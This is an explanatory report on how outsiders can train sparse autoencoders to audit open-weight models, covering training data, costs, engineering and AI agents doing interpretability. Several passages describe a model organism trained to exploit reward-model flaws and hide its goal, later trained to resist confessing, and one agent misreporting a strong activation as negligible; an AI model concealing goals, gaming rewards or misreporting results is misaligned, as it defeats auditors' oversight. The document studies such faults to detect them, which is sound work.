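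The SAE trained only on the Pile yielded substantially fewer misalignment-related features than those trained with chat data. Chat data worked well even without the misalignment examples, so outsiders may not need examples of the fault itself, as long as they use text from the kind of situation in which it appears. But the result is preliminary, according to the write-up, and a firm claim would need more work. With only one SAE per mix, some of the difference could also come from the random seed.

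One counterexample comes from OpenAI, where researchers found similar features in GPT-4o using SAEs trained only on the kind of text used for pretraining. Those SAEs had 2.1 million features, 16 times as many as the ones for Llama, and were trained on about 100 billion tokens, 200 times as many. A large enough SAE may find concepts in web text that a smaller one would miss. That would fit the frequency argument, although the two projects also differed in other ways.

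### Reusing an SAE from the base model

An outsider who finds an SAE for the base version of a model may not need to train a new one for the chat version. *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024) tested SAEs trained on each version of three models on the other version. For Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, an SAE trained on one version preserved the other version's predictions almost as well as that version's own SAE. This was not true of Gemma v1 2B, apparently because chat training had changed that model's weights unusually much.

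The borrowed SAEs also failed on extremely large activations, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and which the researchers left out of most of their tests. Brief further training on five million tokens of activations from the chat version of Mistral-7B fixed this, and the base model's SAE then reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

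These scores are reassuring about common concepts but provide little evidence about rare ones. The researchers used only the Pile, except in a small test on instructions, where both SAEs reconstructed less well. They didn't check whether the adjusted features remained interpretable. A concept the model learned during chat training, such as a habit of deceiving users, could be missing from the borrowed dictionary and remain missing after a short adjustment.

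An outsider can adapt an SAE to a subject, but only if they already know which subject matters. Jacob Drori's *Domain specific SAEs* compared three ways to do this on Gemma 2B. Training a new SAE on text from the chosen domain, or fine-tuning a general one on it, best preserved the model's predictions in that domain. The third method found features that were rarer in web text and that human raters preferred in a blind test. Kissane and colleagues also describe earlier work in which adding synthetic text about bioweapons to the training mix produced more bioweapons features.

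### Text written by the model itself

A model learns to imitate its training data, so the text it writes might stand in for them. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave each model only the start-of-text token and let it continue. They collected roughly 100 million tokens from most models and used this text to train SAEs.

On Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features reappeared when only the random seed changed. The figure was between 13% and 22% with three collections of instructions and answers, a kind of text the model had not been trained to handle. It was 23% with text from the smaller Pythia 1.4B, even though both models had learned from the same data. Using the model's own text therefore seems to help somewhat, though on Pythia 1.4B the benefit over two of the three instruction collections was negligible.

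SAEs trained on web text from the Pile had more reproducible features than those trained on the model's own text in all five models where Cho and colleagues tested both, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that web text already covers most of what these models learned. However, SAEs trained on the model's own text were more useful for classifying texts. In five of seven models, they also had fewer features that were active on more than 10% of random input. Such frequent activity on random input is a sign of a poor feature.

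Text generated by the model may also contain fragments of training documents that someone investigating an unknown fault would never have thought to look for. How useful this is depends on whether the model can reproduce the relevant documents and whether its later training taught it not to.

### A fault described in the training data

Marks and colleagues (2025) built a model organism in which the missing documents mattered greatly. During training, a separate reward model often scores a language model's answers, and its mistakes can teach the language model bad habits. The researchers wanted a model that deliberately exploits such mistakes and hides this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they made one from Claude Haiku 3.5.

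The model first trained on text that included synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study claimed that all reward models share 52 preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. The researchers used the other five to test whether the model would also exploit preferences it knew only from the documents, which would suggest a general goal of pleasing reward models.

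Four human teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success depended crucially on access to the training data. An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found a symptom, but can learn from the training documents what the symptoms have in common.

Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave the same problem to AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, but failed with one trained on text without the synthetic documents. An outsider who trains an SAE on public text has the second kind.

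### Did the SAE work as a search engine?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that the successful SAE may have been a complicated form of "semantic search" over the training data. A feature's label comes from the texts that activate it. If those texts include the fictional study, a feature for reward-model bias comes with excerpts from the study. The auditor then learns about the hidden goal by reading the excerpts, and may learn very little about what the model computes.

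Their experiments support this reading. Agents that could search the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the synthetic documents almost immediately. These agents did so well that interpretability tools gave them no advantage. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they mostly searched that data instead.

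Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained an SAE on generic text, at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Their SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the general idea connecting them. It didn't reliably help agents find the hidden goal, whether or not they could search the training data. The researchers had changed the grading because they thought the original system gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals. Unfair grading is therefore unlikely to explain why SAEs trained without the documents fail, although the two sets of experiments used different auditing agents and aren't directly comparable.

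Another explanation also fits most of these results. The synthetic documents may have mentioned reward-model bias often enough for the SAE to learn a feature for it, just as chat logs produced a good feature for refusal. The SAE would then be detecting something real in the model, and would only have needed suitable text to learn it. Training an SAE on the documents but labeling its features using unrelated text could separate the explanations. If agents still succeeded, the excerpts couldn't be the reason.

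A replication on an open-weight model provides some evidence that an SAE can respond to the fault without being trained on the documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to exploit the same supposed flaws (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They used Goodfire's existing SAE, which had been trained on the original Llama's activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the faulty model's answers was also active wherever the model exploited a bias by quoting a country's population, using unnecessary decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote. The same feature was active on the synthetic documents.

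An outsider probably would not have recognised the feature. In the original Llama, it was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also on text about machine learning. A label based on that text would probably be something like "technical terminology". Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the biases when they looked through the features, and they say they are unsure whether this one would have helped a team uncover the goal. Still, the feature shows that it is too simple to think of an SAE as only a search engine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also recovered the hidden goal without the documents, by training a language model to describe activations in words, so the activations did contain the information.

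### What to do without a good guess

An outsider who can't guess what the missing data contained should expect to find the model's odd behaviours more easily than their causes. Anyone can collect answers in which the model adds chocolate to recipes, but the idea that connects this habit to its unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations may not appear in any text the outsider has. This favours text from the situations in which the model will be used. For a chat model that means conversations in its own chat format, and for a coding model it probably means records of long programming sessions, including ones in which it fails.

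It also makes sense to relabel features using text generated by the suspect model. The feature in the Llama replication looked unremarkable on the SAE's training text, but on the faulty model's answers it was active for a strange collection of habits, which might have made an investigator curious. Relabeling takes much less compute than training a new SAE because the dictionary stays the same.

Sampling from the model may recover some of the missing documents. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues put a marker before the synthetic documents during training so that the model wouldn't reveal its goal when given an empty prompt. Other forms of sampling still worked on that model. Information about reward-model biases appeared in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a text that described an assistant's odd behaviour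 in the third person. But both methods essentially failed on the Llama version after its creators trained it to resist confessing, so an investigator can't count on a model to reproduce the documents that would expose it.

If these samples or an odd answer from the model hint at a subject, the outsider can do a second round, writing or generating text about that subject and fine-tuning the SAE on it. An SAE trained on text about deception will contain deception features whether or not the model deceives anyone, so the outsider has to compare how active those features are in the suspect model with how active they are in an earlier version or a similar model.

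An SAE can lack a feature because of the text it was trained on, as well as the random seed, so a missing feature is not a reason to think the model is sound. The SAE trained on web text for Qwen, for example, lacked a good refusal feature even though the model routinely refused harmful requests.

The model organism may exaggerate how much outsiders lose by not having the training data, since training data rarely include a document that explains a real fault. A model that learned to cheat because its training rewarded passing tests might never have trained on a description of its cheating. The developer would still have a considerable advantage from records of the cheating and the rewards, but might find nothing when searching the training text for an explanation.

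## How much computing power does this take at frontier scale?

Building an SAE mainly requires running the model to record its activations, storing them, and training the SAE. The resources these steps need grow with different factors, so a project that needs little computing power can still produce more activations than can be stored.

### A formula for each cost

Suppose the model uses N weights for each token, and each activation is a list of d numbers (the layer width). The outsider records T tokens, stores each number in b bytes, and trains an SAE with n features. Then, roughly:

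recording = 2 × N × T operations

storage = T × d × b bytes

SAE training = 12 × d × n × T operations

Recording takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The formula leaves out some work in the attention steps, which matters for very long texts. It also assumes a full run through the model, but the run can stop at the layer the outsider wants, which saves about half the work if that layer is in the middle. In a mixture of experts, N counts only the weights active for a given token, but the graphics cards (GPUs) must still hold the rest in memory.

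An SAE has 2 × d × n weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Training takes about six operations per weight for every activation: two to compute the reconstruction and four to work out how the weights should change.

These formulas agree well with figures in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) for SAEs trained at Google DeepMind. For 8 billion tokens at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where d is 3,584 and each number takes four bytes, the storage formula gives 115 TB, and the paper reports about 100 TiB (110 TB). One training step for an SAE with 131,000 features, on a batch of 4,096 activations, took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips running at 50.8% of their rated speed. At that speed, the chips perform about 22 trillion operations in that time, and the training formula gives 23 trillion.

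Training the SAE takes 6dn/N times as much computation as running the model to record its activations, where d is the layer width, n is the number of SAE features and N is the number of active weights. For a model like Kimi K2, with 32 billion active weights and a layer width of 7,168, the two take equal computation when the SAE has about 740,000 features. With fewer features, running the model takes more computation than training the SAE.

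### One layer of a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire recorded 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. Each server, or node, had eight GPUs and processed 14,000 tokens a second, so the job took

3,000,000,000 / 14,000 ≈ 214,000 seconds ≈ 60 node-hours ≈ 476 GPU-hours

Ten nodes running in parallel finished the job in six hours. This speed depended on a modified inference server, the software that runs the model. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware, which would be more than 13,000 GPU-hours.

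Goodfire doesn't name the type of GPU, but the model's memory requirement narrows the choice. A trillion weights take 500 GB at four bits each and 1,000 GB at eight. Eight Nvidia H200s have 1,128 GB in total, enough to hold the weights at either size. At GMI Cloud's listed rental price of $2.60 an hour per H200, the recording would cost about $1,240.

The total depends heavily on the GPU rental rate. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the median on-demand price per GPU-hour was $1.60 for a group of GPUs that includes the H100 and H200, and $5.45 for the newest generation. IntuitionLabs found from price lists that the largest cloud companies charged between $6.88 and $14.24 in September. At those rates, 476 GPU-hours would cost $3,300 to $6,800.

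The recordings took up about 33 TB after compression, roughly a quarter less than the 43 TB given by the storage formula at two bytes per number. They fit on a few large hard drives, but reading them back quickly enough to train on is harder.

Goodfire doesn't give the width of its SAE or the cost of training it, so the training cost has to be estimated. With 131,072 features, one pass over the 3 billion activations, and 400 trillion operations a second per GPU (about 40% of an H200's rated speed), training would take 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 24 GPU-hours, and cost about $60. To finish in three hours on one node, the GPUs would have to read about 3 GB of activations a second.

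One SAE for one layer costs about $1,300 if everything works the first time. Labelling its features would add perhaps 30 GPU-hours, if a 70-billion-weight explainer reads 2,500 tokens about each one. The text may cost more than that if the model has to write it. Goodfire used existing text, whose tokens a model can process in parallel, but a model writes new text one token at a time, which is considerably slower. An outsider who wants billions of tokens from the suspect model's own coding sessions has to pay to generate them first.

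### Smaller models

Six SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 features and all trained on the same 200 million tokens, cost about a dollar in total. The table compares that project with a larger one on Llama 3.1 8B and with Goodfire's. Goodfire measured the recording time for Kimi. The other times come from the formulas, assuming the same speed and price per GPU as before.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Kimi K2 Thinking |
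|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | 2.6 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
| Layer width | 2,304 | 4,096 | 7,168 |
| Tokens | 200 million | 1.28 billion | 3 billion |
| SAEs | 6 with 16,384 features | 1 with 131,072 features | 1 with 131,072 features |
| Storage | 0.9 TB | 10.5 TB | 33 TB (compressed) |
| Recording | 0.7 GPU-hours | 14 GPU-hours | 476 GPU-hours |
| SAE training | 0.4 GPU-hours | 6 GPU-hours | 24 GPU-hours |
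| Estimated cost | $3 | $50 | $1,300 |

The estimate for Gemma is somewhat too high, partly because a real run can stop at the middle layer and use cheaper GPUs. For Kimi, the formula's estimate would have been too low. It gives 133 GPU-hours for recording at 40% of the rated speed, but the measured throughput was only about 11% of the rated speed. When a model is split across eight GPUs, much of the time is probably spent moving data between them. Timing a short recording run first would give a more reliable estimate than the formula alone.

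### More layers, wider dictionaries, repeated runs

A single run through the model computes every layer, so recording all 61 layers of Kimi K2 Thinking takes hardly any more calculation than recording the last one, but storage and SAE training grow in proportion to the number of layers. The recordings would take about 2,000 TB, or 2 petabytes (PB), and each node would have to write about 9 GB a second instead of the 0.15 GB needed for one layer. An outsider without that much disk space could run the model once per layer, but 61 runs would take 29,000 GPU-hours and cost about $75,000. They could also train all the SAEs while the model runs and keep no recordings, but then they would have to run the model again whenever they changed the settings.

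A wider SAE takes more compute to train because it needs more tokens and more computation per token. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the SAE's width. Total training compute therefore grows as n^1.65, so doubling the width roughly triples it. Larger language models also needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error.

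The returns diminish quickly. Gao and colleagues fitted the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, when they made the best use of a given amount of computing power C, as

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is a fraction of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4. Each tenfold increase in C removes only about 18% of the error above the floor of 0.09.

Repeated training runs take comparatively little computing power if the recorded activations are still on disk. Researchers need these runs to choose the sparsity and learning rate, and to check which features reappear with a new random seed. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, although the ratio depends on the model and the infrastructure. They would regenerate activations if disk space were short, disks were slow, or they already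 knew which settings they wanted.

The next table applies all this to Kimi K2 Thinking. Its last row uses the size of OpenAI's largest SAE.

| Project | Recording | SAE training | Storage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 131,072 features, 3 billion tokens | 476 GPU-hours | 24 GPU-hours | 33 TB | $1,300 |
| The same with ten training runs | 476 GPU-hours | 235 GPU-hours | 33 TB | $1,850 |
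| One SAE for each of 61 layers | 476 GPU-hours | 1,430 GPU-hours | 2,000 TB | $5,000 |
| One layer, 16 million features, 40 billion tokens | 6,300 GPU-hours | 6,400–38,000 GPU-hours | 440 TB | $33,000–$116,000 |

The costs cover only GPU time, not disks, staff or failed attempts. The row for 61 layers assumes that writing so much data doesn't slow the model down.

### What developers have spent on their own models

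The largest published SAE projects come from companies studying their own models. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens and had to split its weights 512 ways. They also wrote code that skips features that are inactive on a token, which can reduce the computation by up to a factor of six. The saving accounts for the range in the last row of the table. They still didn't have enough computing power to train this SAE until it stopped improving. An SAE of that size for Kimi would have about 230 billion weights, seven times as many as Kimi uses per token.

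Gemma Scope shows how much computing power it takes to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for a whole model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs. Every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 has six, covering three positions at two widths each, and the 27B version has a few. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Counting versions with different sparsity brings the total to over 2,000. Lieberum and colleagues report saving about 20 PiB (22 PB) of activations and using more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and 20% of that comes to 44,000 GPU-hours, or $110,000, at the speed and price assumed here. In its announcement of the suite, Google DeepMind (2024) put the total at about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B.

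The computation for this suite would cost about as much as a well-funded academic project. Storage is a much bigger obstacle for an outsider, since 22 PB is nearly 700 times what Goodfire stored.

The successor needed about five times as much. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announcement reports about 110 PB of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters, for tools covering Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. The largest of these models has less than a thirtieth as many weights as Kimi K2 Thinking.

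Some of the suite's tools span several layers. A cross-layer transcoder, for example, reads features from each layer's MLP input and uses them to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which helps researchers trace a computation through the model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in the paper *Gemma Scope 2* that the number of weights in a transcoder of this kind grows with the square of the number of layers, because every layer's features need connections to every later layer. Training computation normally grows the same way, but skipping inactive features makes the growth roughly linear. To save time, they started the multi-layer tools from SAEs they had already trained on single layers. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights.

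### Replaying a smaller set of recordings

These storage figures assume that the SAE never trains on the same activation twice. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested whether it could instead train repeatedly on a smaller set. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, varying the width, the total number of training tokens and the number of distinct activations among them. By the training formula, all 96 would take about 140 GPU-hours, or $360.

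Reconstruction improved quickly as more activations were stored, then levelled off. With a budget of 1.28 billion training tokens, an SAE with 16,000 features needed 20 million different activations, each used 64 times, to come within half a percentage point of the best explained variance. This reduced storage from 10.5 TB to 0.16 TB. Doubling the number of features roughly doubled the number of activations needed, so an SAE with 128,000 features needed 160 million, or 1.3 TB.

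Koriagin and colleagues describe the value of replay with an effective number of activations:

N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of different activations, R is the number of times each one is repeated after its first use, and R* measures how soon repetition stops helping. The fitted R* is about 24 for an SAE with 16,000 features and 8 for one with 128,000. For the wider SAE, eight passes over 160 million activations are equivalent to one pass over about 910 million fresh ones. But 128 passes over 10 million activations, the same amount of training, are equivalent to one pass over only 90 million.

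The curve levelled off in the same way at an earlier and a later layer of Llama, in three Qwen3 models, with TopK and JumpReLU, and on mathematical text and Python code. The number of activations needed varied. With 32,000 features and a budget of 640 million tokens, it was 80 million for mathematical text and 40 million for Python code. Each setting had only one training run, so the thresholds are approximate.

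If the result carried over to Kimi, an outsider could record 160 million tokens instead of 3 billion. Recording would fall from 476 GPU-hours to 25, storage from 33 TB to under 2 TB, and total cost from $1,300 to about $130. Nobody has tested the law on a model anywhere near that size, and a trillion-parameter mixture of experts may well need a more varied set of tokens.

For someone looking for a rare fault, I think the saving is less attractive than it looks on paper.

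If a concept appears on a share p of tokens, a random set of U activations will miss it with probability (1 − p)^U, and replaying the set can't add it. A set of 20 million activations has an 82% chance of missing a concept that appears on one token in 100 million. A fault that appears on one token in a million would occur about 20 times in that set, compared with 1,280 times in the full recording.

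Koriagin and colleagues also didn't check whether replay yields the same features as fresh data. Ghosh and colleagues found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features, but they used each activation only once, so their result doesn't show how replay affects features. It is still a reason to compare features across runs before deleting the larger recording.

### What a university group can afford

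University groups can afford nearly everything described here on models of up to about 10 billion weights. Wang and colleagues, at two Chinese universities, trained 90 SAEs on three such models. For *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a group led by Fudan University trained 256 SAEs, covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B at four positions and two widths. By the training formula, this takes about 720 GPU-hours, or $1,900, per billion tokens. The group avoided saving all the activations, which would take about 1 PB per billion tokens, by using a buffer that it refilled and reshuffled during training.

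One layer of a trillion-parameter model is also affordable if the group can get the hardware. The job needs one eight-GPU node for about 60 hours, and using ten nodes only makes it faster. An H200 node costs $320,000 to $420,000 to buy, according to a guide that IntuitionLabs cites, so most groups would have to rent. Renting isn't always easy, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The newest models need more hardware. At four bits per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take 1,400 GB, which is more than eight H200s can hold.

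Most universities cannot build a complete suite for a model of this size, mainly because it requires petabytes of storage. They also cannot build dictionaries with tens of millions of features, or tools that connect every layer to every later layer.

Training SAEs at a few well-spaced layers would be a reasonable compromise. McDougall and colleagues trained their widest SAEs at only four depths, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. Doing the same for Kimi K2 Thinking, with 131,072 features per layer, would raise the GPU cost from $1,300 to about $1,500. The recordings would take up 132 TB, or about 7 TB if replay works as well on Kimi as it does on Llama.

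## What skills does it take, and how much of the work can AI agents do?

Recording one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking and training an SAE on it costs about $1,300 in GPU time, probably less than a week's pay for an engineer who knows how to do it. On a small model, anyone who can write Python can load the model with a standard library, attach a hook (a function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen point) and save the activations. This method is far too slow for a model with a trillion weights. At 100 tokens a second, Goodfire's example of naive speed, processing 3 billion tokens would take almost a year.

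### Recording activations from a fast inference server

Goodfire's engineers avoided this by modifying SGLang, an open-source inference server. Servers like this keep the GPUs busy by rearranging the work, which makes activations harder to collect:

- The server merges requests. If a document of five tokens and one of three arrive together, each layer produces eight activations in a row, with no boundary between the documents.
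- It splits long documents into chunks and processes each chunk separately.
- It shards the model, so that each of the eight GPUs holds a slice of the weights and computes part of a layer's output.
- It can replay a prerecorded sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, which makes it difficult to add code that decides when to save an activation.

Sharding affects where to record. Suppose two GPUs each hold half of an MLP's neurons, and their outputs for one token are (1, 2) and (3, −1). The MLP's full output is the sum, (4, 1). Before the GPUs combine their outputs, each has only its own part of the sum. Afterwards, both have the full sum, so saving it on both would waste space. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after the server had combined the GPUs' outputs and added the result to the stream, so its engineers had nothing to reassemble. They also didn't use CUDA graphs, which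 mainly speed up generating new text, because they only needed the model to read existing text.

The next problem was to get the activations off the GPUs. One layer doesn't produce much data, but if the model had to stop and wait for every transfer, it would run far more slowly. Goodfire's pipeline avoids this in three steps:

1. The GPU copies the activation to a reserved area of its own memory and carries on with the next layer. The server also adds a small record to a queue in the CPU's memory. The record lists where the copy is and which tokens it belongs to, and includes a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
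2. A separate thread on the CPU waits for that signal and then moves the activation to main memory. It uses "pinned" memory, which the operating system can't swap out to disk, so the transfer can run while the GPU keeps calculating.
3. Another thread separates the merged documents, works out each token's position, compresses the activations and writes them to disk.

The third step requires knowledge of the server's internals. If each chunk has 4,096 tokens, the 100th activation in a document's third chunk belongs to token 8,292. This can be hard to work out from the server's records, because some fields change meaning depending on whether the model is reading or writing text.

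If activations were matched to the wrong words, the mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. An SAE trains on activations without their tokens, so its reconstruction score would not change. The error would show up only during labelling, when the explainer model received snippets with the wrong words marked. An easy precaution is to run a few short documents through a slow, simple implementation and compare the results.

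### Two surprises in DeepSeek-R1

An outsider with good recordings and a well-trained SAE still has to work out how to use the features on a particular model. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes what Goodfire's researchers had to learn by trial and error on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights.

Goodfire trained two SAEs on R1's activations, one using a custom set of reasoning data, which it also released, and the other using OpenR1-Math, a large public dataset of mathematical reasoning. The model card labels the release as layer 37. Few independent researchers can run R1, so Goodfire published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly, which people can study without running the model.

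Some features matched behaviours typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, in which the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. There were also features for division and for answering quickly. The researchers asked R1 for 1024 times 2 while steering with the division feature, to see whether it would divide instead.

Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response, but was surprised to find that this failed at the start of R1's chain of thought. Steering worked only after R1 had written its usual opening, something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,".

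The researchers also found unusually large activations towards the end of this opening, whereas they normally see them at the very start of a response. They suggest that the opening was so common in R1's training that the model effectively treats it as part of the prompt. These activations also matter for training an SAE, because discarding only the first token of each text would leave them in.

The second surprise was that steering R1 too hard with some features returned it to its original behaviour. A model steered too hard usually becomes fixated on the concept and then incoherent, but with these features R1 became incoherent only when the researchers increased the strength further. For example, the feature for answering quickly shortened R1's thinking about the meaning of life only within a certain range of strengths.

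Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly recognises when its activations are badly disturbed and corrects course, as it does when a line of reasoning fails. If reasoning models in general do this, suppressing a behaviour such as dishonesty may be harder than it looks, because the model could work around the change. But the researchers say they had not systematically investigated how often either effect occurs or what causes it. A useful test would be to steer DeepSeek-V3 in the same way, since it has the same architecture but is not a reasoning model. In the release, Goodfire also reported no systematic test of whether the features explain or control misbehaviour.

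Whether or not either hypothesis is right, someone who steered R1 from the first token, or tried only one very large strength, might see no change and wrongly conclude that the feature had no effect. Reading R1's output is enough to notice that it tends to begin with "Okay,", but it takes experiments to discover that this matters for steering. Each new model may have its own quirks, so a failed intervention is weak evidence until the investigator has varied both the starting point and the strength.

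### What now comes ready-made

On many smaller models, an outsider can start without training anything. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models in five sizes, and SAELens can load a public SAE with one function call. Neuronpedia lets people search more than 50 million features and other directions by label or by running their own text through a model. It also lets them steer models in a web browser. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

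Training a new SAE is also fairly simple if the model is small enough for the standard libraries. SAELens automates the process, but the user still has to choose the layer, the text and the training settings. Decode Research warns that the default settings may not be optimal and suggests starting from the settings file of a published SAE.

Researchers without enough GPUs can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared hardware. According to NDIF's *Get Started* page, these include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. Researchers write experiments with NNsight, a Python library that can read or change any step of the model's computation. They can develop an experiment on a small model on their own computer, then send the same code to NDIF. When a model is split across GPUs, as Llama 3.1 405B is, NDIF runs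 the experiment across all the parts and returns the combined result, so the user doesn't need to know how the model is divided.

NNsight is available worldwide, but NDIF restricts the publicly funded hardware to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to its page *The Fabric*. NDIF also has a web application for people who don't write code.

A free library now handles some of the engineering that Goodfire did for Kimi. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes the library, which Neuronpedia built to run its own site and released in August 2026. It is based on vLLM, another fast inference server, and uses the same names for 34 recording points across different model designs, including those with several parallel residual streams. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes over 40 times as many tokens a second as Hugging Face's standard Transformers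 library. A companion tool recommends which GPUs to rent for a given model.

The developers compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in several of the other tools. Outsiders could easily mistake a software error for an odd property of the model, so it is sensible to run an important experiment in two different libraries.

Ready-made tools are scarcest for the largest models. In June 2026, Goodfire's Hugging Face page had SAEs for R1 but none for Kimi K2 Thinking, so anyone else who wanted one would have had to repeat the work. Hosted tools can also disappear. Goodfire released its SAE for Llama 3.3 70B through a web demo and an API but discontinued both in February 2026, according to an update to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. People can still download and use the SAE itself.

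### An AI agent runs experiments for a non-expert

An AI agent can write the code for these libraries, run it and interpret the results. *J-space, open models* (July 2026) describes how Elie, who is "not an expert in this domain", worked with one. Elie had read an Anthropic paper on the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model's output, and wanted to know how the results extended to open models. Elie discussed ideas with Claude Fable, then let it suggest more experiments and run them "autonomously (almost)" on a computing cluster. Fable also wrote the article, which Elie helped to revise.

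The six experiments covered questions such as how long a change at one layer keeps affecting later tokens, when this structure appears in training, and whether it transfers between models. Elie would not have had time to do them alone, and would not have thought of some of them.

The first experiment shows why this work needs careful checking. It measured how strongly a change at one token affects the model's output at later tokens. In one middle layer, the effect seemed to fade very little between 12 and 96 tokens after the change. But the texts were only 128 tokens long, so the experiment could measure the effect at 96 tokens only for changes made in about the first 30 tokens. On texts of 4,096 tokens, the effect at 96 tokens in a Qwen model was 26% of the effect at 12 tokens, down from 56%, so much of the apparent persistence came from the short texts. The code had worked as intended,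 so a non-expert could easily have published the first chart.

### How well agents find features

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents can find the SAE feature for a given concept, a task that anyone with a public SAE faces. It uses an SAE with 131,072 features for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and 20 concepts such as Portuguese text, cats and clinical symptoms. The agent writes its own test texts, sees which features they activate and how strongly, and submits one feature. Ten agents attempted each concept three times, and the benchmark compared their choices with reference features chosen by experts.

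| Measure | Best agent | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence: how highly the feature ranks in the dictionary on relevant text | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 |
| Selectivity: how well it separates relevant text from similar text | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Steering: how much it adds the concept to the model's output | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |
| Average of the three | 65.8 (Kimi K3) | 85.6 |

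The agents came close to the experts on selectivity but were far behind on steering. For steering, an AI judge rated from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appeared in the output. The experts' features raised the rating by 2.3 points more than the controls did, and the best agent's features raised it by 1.3 points more.

This probably understates what agents could do. While searching, they could record activations but not steer, so they had to choose a feature without testing its effects, but some of the experts' features came from Neuronpedia's ready-made steering examples. A feature's label is a weak guide to how well it steers, so an agent that could test steering might close much of the gap with the experts.

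The agents' mistakes in reading their own results are harder to excuse. In two cases, an agent designed a good test and then ignored the result. In one run, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature for Portuguese that had scored higher on the English translation of its test sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that was strongly active, at 70.25, on a medical history with no symptoms in it, and dismissed this as negligible in its report.

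AI agents could also check their own findings well. While searching for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that was active on sentences about cats, and tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The candidate was active on those too, so the agent concluded that the candidate responded to the letters "cat" and chose the experts' feature instead.

### Explaining parts of a model

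Some agents also try to explain circuits, the groups of attention heads and MLPs that carry out a particular task. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. This meant the right explanation for each of the 163 components was also known. The agent observed a component, proposed what it did, and wrote code to test the idea by changing the component's activity.

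With the best language model for each measure, the agent chose the correct role out of five for 79% of components and correctly described 83% of the overall tasks. Always choosing the most common role would have been correct for 44% of components. The agent's descriptions of individual components were less accurate, averaging at most 0.59 out of 1.

The stronger models usually proposed sensible explanations but failed more often when testing them. Some test plans were incomplete, and some code didn't run. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code executions finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components in an addition circuit from Llama 3 8B, a normally trained model.

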